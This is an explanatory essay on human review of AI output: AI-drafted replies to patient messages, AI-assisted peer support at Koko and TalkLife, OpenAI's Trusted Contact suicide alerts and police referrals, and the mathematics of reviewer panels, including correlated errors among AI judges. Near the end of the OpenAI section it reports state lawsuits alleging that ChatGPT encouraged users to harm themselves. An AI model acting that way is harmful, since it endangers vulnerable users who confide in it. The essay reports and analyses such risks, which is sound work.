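NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that in New York, replies that began from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for other replies. But clinicians chose when to use a draft, and they may have done so for easier messages. The system also drafted a reply to every incoming message, although 80 per cent of the messages never received a reply, so staff had more text to look through for no benefit. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a longer pilot that did find an average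 saving of 13 seconds per reply, with support staff saving 23 seconds and clinicians only three.

Many clinicians like the drafts. In the Stanford pilot, clinicians' scores for workload and exhaustion improved even though they saved no time, perhaps because editing is less tiring than composing. But a doctor who finds the work easier because some of the thinking is already done may also be less likely to notice what the draft left out.

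### How much of a draft a clinician would keep

Uptake is low partly because drafts often differ from what the clinician wants to write. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference at Dartmouth Health, a rural hospital system in the eastern United States. The researchers collected 146,000 exchanges between 10,105 patients and their primary care clinicians, and used 144,000 of them to train AI models. They tested the drafts on a few hundred messages, and none of the drafts went to patients.

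For the main tests, experienced clinicians wrote the reply they would send if they had unlimited time. An AI judge then compared each draft with the clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, and counted matches (*M*), sentences the clinician would have to add (*A*) and sentences they would have to delete (*D*). Precision is *M*/(*M* + *D*), the share of the draft worth keeping. Recall is *M*/(*M* + *A*), the share of the desired reply that the draft already contains. The final score combines the two as 2*M*/(2*M* + *A* + *D*), which is 1 for a draft that needs no edits and 0 for one with no matches.

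The best of the large commercial models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26, and the best of the small models trained on Dartmouth's data scored 0.25. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as a 25 to 26 per cent reduction in editing. That reduction is less useful than it sounds, because Gemini's precision was 0.20 and its recall 0.43. For a reply of ten sentences, a typical draft would supply about four, leaving the clinician to write the other six and delete about 17 unwanted ones. Deleting a sentence is quicker than writing one, but the clinician has to read it first.

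Another clinician's reply would not have been much more useful as a draft. When the researchers compared clinicians' replies with each other in the same way, the average score was 0.24. A draft can score low without being wrong, because two good replies to the same patient can differ a great deal. The doctor may only have wanted to word the reply differently or make other points.

Some edits changed the medical content of the reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply saying that the medication might require some changes to her diet. The physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Pregnancy might explain the nausea and affect the choice of drugs.

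This was a common kind of disagreement. Before training, the small models explained and recommended far more than clinicians did and hardly ever asked anything:

| Share of replies that include | Clinicians | Small models before training | Small models after theme-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| An assessment of the medical problem | 34% | 89% | 28% |
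| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |
| What to do if things get worse | 22% | 18% | 25% |

To change this, the researchers identified eight themes in clinicians' replies, such as empathy, questions about symptoms and backup plans. They trained the models to prefer replies that handled these themes well, which improved the drafts by 33 per cent. Dartmouth announced that the gain came from adapting the AI to individual physicians, but the researchers had trained the models on how clinicians write in general. Seegmiller and colleagues recommend adapting drafts to each doctor as the next step, because clinicians differ so much.

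Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when doctors have to edit fewer than 30 per cent of them. Newer systems may be getting closer to that. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues had six clinicians rate drafts for 51 messages from cancer patients without knowing which system had written them. On a five-point scale, drafts from two systems run by the hospital averaged 4.3 and 4.4, compared with 3.0 for drafts from the tool built into the records software. The clinicians also expected to edit the hospital systems' drafts less. The study did not measure editing time or establish that the drafts were safe.

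Adapting drafts to each doctor's writing style would make errors harder to see. Doctors can easily spot a sentence they would never write, and the awkwardness of a generic draft may prompt them to read the rest more carefully.

### Ways to keep reviewers alert

Warning doctors about automation bias doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice.

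The evidence for asking reviewers to commit to their own answer first is stronger outside medicine. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice on choosing healthier ingredients for a meal. These reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than explanations from the AI did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. A clinic that chose software by staff satisfaction might reject the most effective designs.

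Before the draft reply to a portal message appears, the doctor could type one line naming the most dangerous thing the message could mean. Writing that line might have made the vomiting child's doctor think of ketoacidosis. For themes on which clinicians disagree, Seegmiller and colleagues similarly propose that the software suggest a topic to cover and leave the wording to the doctor.

Another option is to highlight the parts of a draft that the AI is uncertain about. This could help with a doubtful dose or drug name. It would have done little for the child, because the draft's information about stomach viruses may have been accurate, and highlighting doesn't show that a warning is missing.

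A separate AI checker can also look for omissions. Chen and colleagues built one that compares each draft with up to five replies that clinicians had written to similar messages. They tested it on 100 drafts, about half of which they chose because an automatic check had flagged them. A physician found errors in 57. When the checker had to name the exact type of error, it caught 58 per cent of errors (recall) and 44 per cent of its alarms were correct (precision), compared with 29 and 23 per cent without the earlier replies. The test did not measure how doctors would respond to the alarms. They might ignore them after a few false ones, or stop reading carefully when no alarm appeared.

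A clinic could test whether its reviewers are paying attention by mixing a few faulty drafts into the queue, blocking them from reaching patients and telling doctors at once about any errors they miss. Airport security services do something similar when they insert images of fictitious weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners inspect. The test would help keep doctors alert and measure what hospitals most need to know, the share of serious errors that their doctors catch. The usual substitute is how much doctors edit, but Wang and Wang warn that a low editing rate can mean good drafts, superficial review or automation bias. They recommend both random audits and audits aimed at the riskiest messages. Whether a second reviewer would catch more errors depends on how often two people miss the same error.

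### AI wording for volunteers who support people in distress

Peer support services, where volunteers without clinical training exchange messages with people in distress, tried AI-assisted writing at about the same time. The main worry in these services was that volunteers might sound cold or say something unhelpful, rather than miss a diagnosis.

Ashish Sharma and colleagues tested an AI writing assistant called HAILEY with 300 volunteers from TalkLife, a large online peer support platform (*Human–AI collaboration enables more empathic conversations in text-based peer-to-peer mental health support*, 2023). After writing a reply to a post, a volunteer could ask HAILEY for feedback. It then suggested a sentence to insert or a replacement for an existing one, which the volunteer could accept, change or ignore. The researchers randomly assigned half of the volunteers to write without it.

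Replies written with HAILEY scored 19.6 per cent higher for empathy, and the gain was 38.9 per cent among volunteers who said they found it hard to give support. An AI model calculated these scores, which is a weakness when an AI has also suggested the wording. But other TalkLife users who compared replies also preferred those written with HAILEY, by 47 to 37 per cent. For safety, the volunteers worked outside the live platform and nobody in distress received their replies. The trial therefore could not show whether the replies made anyone feel better, or how people would feel about the AI's part in them.

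In January 2023 Rob Morris, co-founder of the non-profit peer support service Koko, announced on Twitter that the service had used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to help provide support to about 4,000 people. The AI drafted messages and human helpers supervised them. Morris wrote that recipients rated these messages higher than those people had written alone, and that response times fell by half. Koko nevertheless soon withdrew the feature. Morris explained that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them, because simulated empathy felt empty.

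Many readers took this to mean that Koko had experimented on people in distress without telling them. Researchers and ethicists criticised the lack of informed consent and ethics board review. Morris replied that the feature was opt-in, that Koko had not paired anyone with GPT-3 without their knowledge, and that he had worded his first post badly. The dispute was partly about whose agreement counts. A helper who opts in has agreed to use an AI tool, but the person who wrote to Koko for comfort is the one whose account of their distress goes into the model and who has to decide how much the reply is worth.

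Morris's account of why the messages stopped working is the founder's observation, not the result of a controlled comparison. Hu and colleagues summarise better evidence from medicine, a 2025 survey experiment by Cavalier and colleagues with 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee. Respondents preferred AI-drafted replies to doctors' own, whether or not they knew about the AI, though knowing slightly reduced their satisfaction. Patients may care less about who wrote an explanation of their test results than about who wrote an expression of sympathy.

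### California's exemption for reviewed messages

Under California's Assembly Bill 3030, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's health must include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and clear instructions for reaching a human. Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025. The law does not cover messages about appointments, billing and other administrative matters. It also does not cover a peer support service like Koko, unless the service counts as a health facility or clinic.

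The law drops both requirements if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. There is a reasonable case for this exemption, since the provider has taken responsibility for the content, as they would for a letter an assistant had typed. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have someone check the messages and keeps patients from seeing so many disclaimers that they stop noticing them.

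The law's weakness is that, like the Illinois act on AI therapy, it does not define review. If the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment had been answering real patients in California, 15 of the 20 would have sent the child's parents a reply that missed the ketoacidosis. Each reply would have qualified for the exemption as long as the doctor had read the draft before sending it, even without changing anything. The parents would then have received dangerous advice under their doctor's name, with no sign that software had written it.

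A disclaimer might not have saved the child either. Parents who learn that AI drafted a message still cannot tell whether the advice is wrong, and they might trust it more if they heard that a doctor had checked it. Instructions for reaching a human could matter more, particularly if they listed the symptoms that call for emergency care. California could keep the exemption from the disclaimer and still require those instructions in every AI-drafted message about symptoms, which would add almost no work for the doctor.

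UC San Diego Health told patients about the AI before any law required it. During the 2023 pilot, the system by default added a line to each reply that began as an AI draft, stating that part of the message was generated automatically and that the named doctor had reviewed and edited it. This is more informative than a bare disclaimer or no notice, because it discloses the software's role and identifies the person responsible. But the claim of editing is false when a doctor sends a draft unchanged.

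## Reviewers of ChatGPT conversations flagged for suicide risk

OpenAI uses software to find ChatGPT conversations in which somebody may be in danger, because it could not hire enough people to read every conversation and few users would want that. Since May 2026, adults have been able to sign up for a feature called Trusted Contact. If the software and a human reviewer both conclude that a user may be at serious risk of suicide, OpenAI alerts a friend or relative whom the user chose in advance.

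### From nomination to alert

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the user nominates one adult in the settings. That person has a week to accept an invitation that explains the role. If they decline or don't answer, the feature stays off until the user finds somebody else. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds that the feature works only on personal accounts, so it does not cover a student who confides in ChatGPT through a university account.

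Once the contact has accepted, software monitors the user's conversations for signs of serious risk. When it finds them, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text or app. The message says that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in, but it includes no part of the chat.

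OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will warn the user before any reviewer reads a conversation for this purpose. The user can then call the contact before OpenAI does. A user who regrets confiding in ChatGPT can instead remove the contact in the settings at any time, but OpenAI does not explain whether removal would stop an alert already under review.

Suppose Ana, who stopped her antidepressant because she thought she was pregnant, had nominated her sister and later told ChatGPT that she no longer wanted to live. Her sister would learn that suicide had come up, but not about the suspected pregnancy or the stopped antidepressant. This protects Ana's privacy but leaves her sister without the two facts that would best explain what was wrong.

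OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask plainly about suicide, and to call emergency services if they think the person is in immediate danger. But however fast the reviewers work, a contact may not see an alert sent at night until the morning. OpenAI tells users that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service and that they should not rely on it alone.

### A separate route for threats to others

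OpenAI reviews threats against other people without requiring users to opt in. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process. Software flags an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context, including any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time. Users can appeal against a ban.

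OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Cheon and colleagues recommend the same approach. Teenagers are a partial exception, because parents who have linked their account to their child's may receive an alert after human review. Altman has suggested that OpenAI might reasonably call the authorities when a minor seriously discusses suicide and the parents cannot be reached. However, ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* noted that the company had no written policy on this at the time.

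OpenAI staff have come into conflict over when to call the police. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which investigators pushed for many more referrals than the usual 15 to 30 a year. The legal team argued for more privacy. OpenAI argued for restraint on the grounds that police who turn up unannounced can greatly distress a young person and their family.

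At about that time, OpenAI's software flagged an 18-year-old Canadian who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees examined the messages, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*. Some wanted to tell the Canadian police, while others doubted the case met the company's standard. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. In February 2026, a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, and police identified the same user as the suspect. Altman apologised, and OpenAI now says it would refer such an account to the police.

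Referrals have since risen steeply. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports the company's figure for July to September and notes that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison. Compared with the *Journal*'s figure of 15 to 30 a year, the annual rate has risen at least 25-fold. Growth in ChatGPT's audience could not explain an increase that large, so OpenAI has evidently become much readier to call the police.

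OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, but it has not disclosed how many led to an arrest or turned out to be mistaken. One case it cites involves a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. Police held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies the charge and objects that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the investigators could not tell whether the chatbot had encouraged him or was playing along with a story.

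### How many users write about suicide

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (abnormally high energy and often reckless confidence), with some overlap between the two groups. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

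OpenAI calls the figures an initial analysis that may change materially. Such conversations are so rare that a small difference in how the company measures them can change the result greatly. The figures are based on what users write, not on diagnoses. The 0.15 per cent leaves out people who only hint at suicide or never mention it to a chatbot, and may include some who were writing fiction.

### Why most flags could be false

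OpenAI has not published the accuracy of its detector, so any calculation has to assume one. On OpenAI's estimate, 1,500 of every million weekly users are real cases. A detector with 80 per cent recall would find 1,200 of them and miss 300. If it also wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of the other 998,500 users, it would add about 5,000 false flags, and about one flag in five would be real.

If *p* is the share of users who are real cases, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, precision is *pr*/(*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote, comparing its task to screening for a rare disease.

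A stricter threshold reduces the false flags but misses more people. The detectors in this table are all invented:

| Recall and false-alarm rate | Real cases flagged | Real cases missed | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 2% | 1,425 | 75 | 19,970 | 7% |
| 80% and 0.5% | 1,200 | 300 | 4,993 | 19% |
| 60% and 0.1% | 900 | 600 | 999 | 47% |
| 40% and 0.02% | 600 | 900 | 200 | 75% |

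Moving from the second row to the third spares about 4,000 people a false flag and loses another 300 who were at risk.

Human review makes a looser threshold more tolerable, because reviewers can dismiss false flags before anyone outside the company hears of them. If reviewers dismissed 90 per cent of the false flags in the second row and confirmed 90 per cent of the real ones, about 1,080 justified alerts and 500 mistaken ones would go out. But reviewers could not help the 300 people the software missed, and they would wrongly dismiss the flags for another 120.

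These figures apply only if every user has a trusted contact. If only 1 per cent of users had one, and they were no more at risk than other people, the second detector would flag 12 real cases per million users and about 50 false ones. Another 1,485 people at risk would have no contact to alert. But people who sign up may well be at higher risk than average. If their risk were five times as high, the detector would flag 60 real cases, and more than half of its flags would be correct. Either way, a service with low uptake would gain more from enrolling people than from improving its detector.

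The same arithmetic shows why the 0.15 per cent estimate is uncertain. Suppose researchers estimated the number of real cases by counting the flags and subtracting the expected false alarms. The second detector produces about 6,190 flags per million users. If its false-alarm rate were 0.6 per cent instead of 0.5, the same number of flags would imply only about 240 real cases, not 1,500. OpenAI may have used a better method, but it has not described it in enough detail for outsiders to check.

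### What a reviewer can tell from the text

A reviewer can easily dismiss some conversations that were flagged by mistake, such as a novelist's draft scene or a teacher's question about how to help a pupil. A reviewer can also notice that an innocent-looking question follows an hour of despairing messages. But the reviewer cannot ask the user anything, whereas the physicians who watched the Boston chats could speak to the patient within minutes. The reviewer also cannot tell whether the user is alone, has exaggerated, or has already phoned a friend.

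The relevant text may also be in another conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes *safety summaries*, short notes that carry warning signs from one chat to the next for a limited time. In internal tests, the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. They help ChatGPT choose a careful reply, and OpenAI does not mention whether reviewers see them. A reviewer who saw them would have more context but would have to allow for mistakes in the notes.

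Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies to people in distress as desirable or undesirable agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI has published no agreement figure for the separate task of judging how much danger the user is in.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, local police knew more about the suspect than OpenAI's staff, who had only her account to go on. Police had been to her home several times over mental health concerns, and at one point firearms were temporarily removed. OpenAI's staff also debated the case of a Texas teenager who had acted out a shooting at his own school with ChatGPT in hours-long sessions, and again the company did not call the police. As far as its employees knew, he had not gone on to hurt anyone. His messages may have looked at least as alarming as the Tumbler Ridge suspect's, which are easy to recognize as a warning now.

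### A false alert and a missed one

A mistaken alert tells a contact the user chose that the user has been talking about suicide, which may be untrue and which the user may never have wanted them to hear. A partner chosen as the contact may also later become the cause of the user's distress. NDTV expects some users to feel that the alerts violate a space they had thought private. If those users stop confiding in ChatGPT as a result, they will also stop seeing its suggestions to call a crisis line.

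Still, a mistaken alert will often lead to nothing worse than an awkward phone call. OpenAI's guidance for contacts cites research showing that asking people about suicide does not make them more suicidal. Mistakenly sending the police unannounced is much more serious.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a missed case. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. In the autumn of 2024, her mother knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and attributed this to her job search. Rottenberg later died by suicide. Nobody in her life knew what she had told ChatGPT, which is the best argument for a feature like Trusted Contact, although it could have helped her only if she had signed up.

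How sure a reviewer should be depends on how the harm of missing a real case compares with the harm of a false alert. If missing a real case is *k* times as bad, it makes sense to send an alert if the chance that the case is real exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 20 for a message to a friend, the threshold is about 5 per cent. If a needless police visit does five times as much harm as a needless message, *k* falls to 4 for calling the police and the threshold rises to 20 per cent. Nobody can measure *k* precisely, but the comparison supports OpenAI's choice to send suicide alerts to a friend and to require strong evidence before it calls the police.

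### Uptake and missing figures

The feature is easy to overlook. When NPR (2026) tested it in September, a new user completed sign-up without seeing any mention of it. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT at first suggested that she might be thinking of another app. Gaby Raila, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the feature was not yet available in voice conversations but that the company was working on this. In typed chats, ChatGPT may suggest setting up the feature when a user seems to be in serious distress. Raila described "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

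Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, would prefer OpenAI to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. This seems right, since a contact has up to a week to accept, which may be too late for someone already in crisis. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman doubts that a chatbot's suggestion will persuade people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, because suicidal people often believe they are a burden to others. She thinks the feature could still help some of them, but wants research on its effects before concluding that it saves lives. People in peer support groups run by another psychologist, Ursula Whiteside, had asked for something similar so that they could choose a contact while they were thinking clearly.

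Before the launch, a more hostile opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) accused OpenAI of failing to monitor systematically for harm or report it openly, and of preferring public relations gestures to a safe product. OpenAI has since promised a Community Safety Report every six months, beginning in early 2027, but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to any particular figures. Its current transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, records 28 emergency requests from governments and 126,597 child safety reports for the first half of 2026, but has nothing on Trusted Contact.

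OpenAI has not published how many people have a trusted contact, how many conversations the software flags, how many alerts go out or how many of them are mistaken. It also has not disclosed how often reviewers meet the one-hour target or whether the alert system makes anyone safer. The nearest outside evidence is about teenagers. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* cites an October 2026 report by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which found that alerts to parents about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all.

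Lawsuits may reveal some of the figures, but they mainly concern what ChatGPT told people, so they may reveal little about the reviewers. Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their claims that ChatGPT has encouraged some users to harm themselves and that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. OpenAI responded by citing its parental controls and other protections for young users. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) also counts dozens of private suits and notes that no court has established the states' allegations. A California court is handling a number of the private cases together. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement until the facts emerge.

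Other companies have disclosed little about similar work. In a blog post, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) reports that Anthropic referred two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks and had not published a threshold for doing so. At least one involved an alleged threat against Anthropic's chief executive, so it is comparable to OpenAI's process for threats to others and has no bearing on suicide alerts.

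OpenAI could publish its precision without exposing anyone's chats to new readers, because the reviewers have already judged every flag. Recall is much harder to measure, because reviewers would have to look for real cases among the conversations the software did not flag. With the 80 per cent detector, they would have to check about 3,300 unflagged users to find one person it had missed. A reliable figure would require reading the private conversations of many thousands of people who had given no sign of being in danger.

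## When several people judge better than one

A clinic or chatbot company that worries about its reviewers' mistakes can ask more than one person to judge each case. The classic mathematical argument for this is the jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes it for a group that decides by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that members' errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is right more often than a smaller one, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as it grows.

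If each member is right with probability *p*, the probability that a majority of three is right is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are. For members who are right 70 per cent of the time, this is 34.3 + 44.1 = 78.4 per cent. A majority of five reaches 83.7 per cent, and a majority of eleven about 92 per cent. But if each member is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority does worse than a single member. A majority of three is then right 35 per cent of the time, and a majority of five 32 per cent.

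### Majority vote or a single objection

Reviewers can be weak judges of the drafts that matter most. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, doctors caught only a third of the serious errors. Suppose three independent reviewers each catch one bad draft in three. If at least two must object to stop a draft, the panel catches 7 bad drafts in 27, or about 26 per cent, which is worse than one reviewer working alone. If a single objection is enough, the panel misses a bad draft only when all three reviewers miss it, so it catches 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 per cent.

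The stricter rule also stops more good drafts. Suppose each reviewer wrongly objects to one good draft in ten:

| Who must object to stop the draft | Bad drafts caught | Good drafts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer | 33% | 10% |
| At least two of three | 26% | 3% |
| Any one of three | 70% | 27% |
| At least five of nine | 14% | 0.1% |
| At least three of nine | 62% | 5% |
| Any one of nine | 97% | 61% |

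The aggregation rule makes more difference here than the number of reviewers. Adding six reviewers under the majority rule lowers the catch rate from 26 to 14 per cent, while changing the rule for the original three raises it to 70 per cent.

*Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) explains why majorities can fail like this. Condorcet's theorem gives each member a single accuracy, but a reviewer can err either by passing a bad draft or by stopping a good one. If one draft in 20 is bad, the reviewers in the table judge 87 per cent of all drafts correctly, mainly because they pass most of the good ones. As the panel grows, the majority approves nearly everything. Its accuracy approaches 95 per cent, the same as approving every draft, and not the near-perfect accuracy that the theorem seems to predict for a large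 panel.

To reduce both kinds of error, a large panel must set its threshold, or *quorum*, between the share of members who object to a good draft and the share who object to a bad one, which in this example are 10 and 33 per cent. With a quorum of a quarter, a panel of nine needs three objections to exceed it, and this rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer. A panel of three can catch more bad drafts than a single reviewer only by raising more false alarms.

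Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are bad. Letting any one of three reviewers stop a draft, instead of relying on a single reviewer, catches about 19 more bad drafts but also stops about 162 more good ones. Leaving aside the extra wages, this is worthwhile if sending a bad draft is at least nine times as harmful as delaying a good one. That is probably true for a question about chest pain, but probably not for one about a repeat prescription.

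Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, studied group judgement in breast screening, using 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists. On average, a radiologist recalled 76 per cent of the women who had cancer and 34 per cent of those who did not. The researchers used a computer to form random groups of radiologists and apply different voting rules to their readings. Depending on how many votes a recall required, groups of five could either catch 86 per cent of the cancers with about the same rate of false alarms as a single radiologist, or cut false alarms to 23 per cent and catch about as many cancers. The gains levelled off at around nine radiologists.

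These groups also outperformed their own best member, but *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a study of spine images, found that groups did so only when their members were about equally good. If a reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time votes with two who are right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 79 per cent of the time. Wolf and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the member's past accuracy. In the example, these weights would let the expert outvote the other two every time. But a clinic can set them only if it has measured how accurate its reviewers are, and few clinics have done so.

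### How shared mistakes shrink a panel

The radiologists gained less from pooling their judgments than they would have if their errors had been independent. Five average readers with independent errors could have caught 91 per cent of the cancers by simple majority while recalling only 21 per cent of the healthy women. The real groups did worse on both measures, probably partly because some tumours are hard for anyone to see.

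Keeping reviewers apart does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes that can lead people who never speak to each other into the same mistake, such as shared evidence, shared training and a noisy room. For reviewers of AI advice, the draft they all read is another common cause. If it makes a wrong diagnosis of a stomach virus sound convincing, three reviewers may all accept it.

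For averages, the loss is easy to calculate. Suppose each of *n* clinicians estimates the risk in the draft reply to Ana's question about her antidepressant. Their errors have equal variance, and the correlation between any two members' errors is *r*. The average of their estimates then has an error variance (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of one clinician. Since the average of *m* independent clinicians would have 1/*m* times that variance, the panel is worth

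*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent members. Five people with *r* = 0.4 are worth 5/2.6, or about 1.9. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had likewise concluded that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. There is also a ceiling of 1/*r*, which *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives for panels of AI judges. At *r* = 0.4, even 100 members are worth less than 2.5. Lowering *r* to 0.1 makes the original five worth 3.6, so five people who make different mistakes are better than 100 who tend to make the same ones.

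The formula is only a guide for yes-or-no votes, but correlation also weakens the single-objection rule. Two independent reviewers who each catch a third of bad drafts together catch 56 per cent. If the correlation between their misses is 0.4, they catch 47 per cent. If they always miss the same drafts, they catch only a third, the same as one reviewer alone.

AI reviewers seem particularly prone to shared mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so all nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and five were worth almost two. Their majority was right 72 per cent of the time, whereas independent models with the same individual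 error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time. On three sets of questions, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes by the same measure, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

According to Kohli's figures, a company that replaced a second human reviewer with a second or third AI model because it costs almost nothing would get much less independence than one would expect from the number of models.

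A panel can't make up for evidence that misleads all its members. If Ana forgot to mention another drug she takes, every reviewer may approve a dangerous answer. Calling her to ask what else she takes would help more than adding a hundred reviewers, which would only make the approval look more convincing.

### What a group leaves unsaid

Discussion might overcome this problem when one member knows something the others do not. Psychologists test this with *hidden profiles*, tasks in which the facts everyone has favour the wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that individual members hold. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in 1985 with groups of students who chose between candidates for student president.

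A panel on Ana's case could face the same difficulty. Its three members, her doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, all know two reasons to restart the drug, which are that she felt well on it and that her symptoms began when she stopped. Only the doctor knows that she once had a manic episode while taking it. Only the pharmacist knows that she has just collected a medicine that interacts with it, and only the nurse knows that she fainted last month. If they count each fact equally, each member sees two reasons to restart and one against. All three therefore vote to restart, although together they know three reasons against and two in favour.

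Groups often fail to combine facts that different members hold. *Consilience* (2026) summarises a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups talked much more about facts everyone knew than about facts only one member knew. Groups whose facts were split among members were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information.

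Mojzisch and Schulz‐Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, blame the small amount of information that groups exchange overall, rather than a preference for discussing what others can confirm. They also found that groups sometimes missed the answer even when the discussion went well, which they attribute to limits in how individuals handle the information. A chair may therefore not solve the problem just by asking quiet members to speak.

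*Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, a review of 15 studies, reports that groups of doctors diagnosed more accurately when they had complete information, or when someone prompted them to pool what they knew before deciding. Each member of Ana's panel could write down any fact that may be missing from the file before anyone gives an opinion. This would achieve little for three reviewers who have only her message and the draft, because they have no private facts to share.

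*Consilience* reports that groups of AI agents reproduce many of the failures of human groups. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes tasks that one agent can solve when it has all the facts, but that a group can solve only if its members share their clues. Splitting a patient's record among several AI agents could therefore cause a problem that one agent with the whole record would avoid.

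### Groups that talk themselves further

Discussion can also push a group further in the direction its members already leaned, which psychologists call *group polarisation*. If three reviewers of a flagged conversation each think it is probably harmless, they will mostly offer one another reasons to dismiss it. Each hears some new reasons and may end up surer that the conversation is harmless. People may also take a stronger position once they learn that others share their view.

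Early research on this was about risk. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* describes five decades of mixed findings and reports an overall shift towards risk across 126 effect sizes from 33 articles. But a panel whose members start out cautious may become more cautious, and send more alerts than any of them would have sent alone.

If panels shift in different directions, averaging their answers can cancel out some of the shifts. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested this with 5,180 people at a live event in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*. Participants first answered eight numerical questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Then, in groups of five, they had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, they answered all eight again alone.

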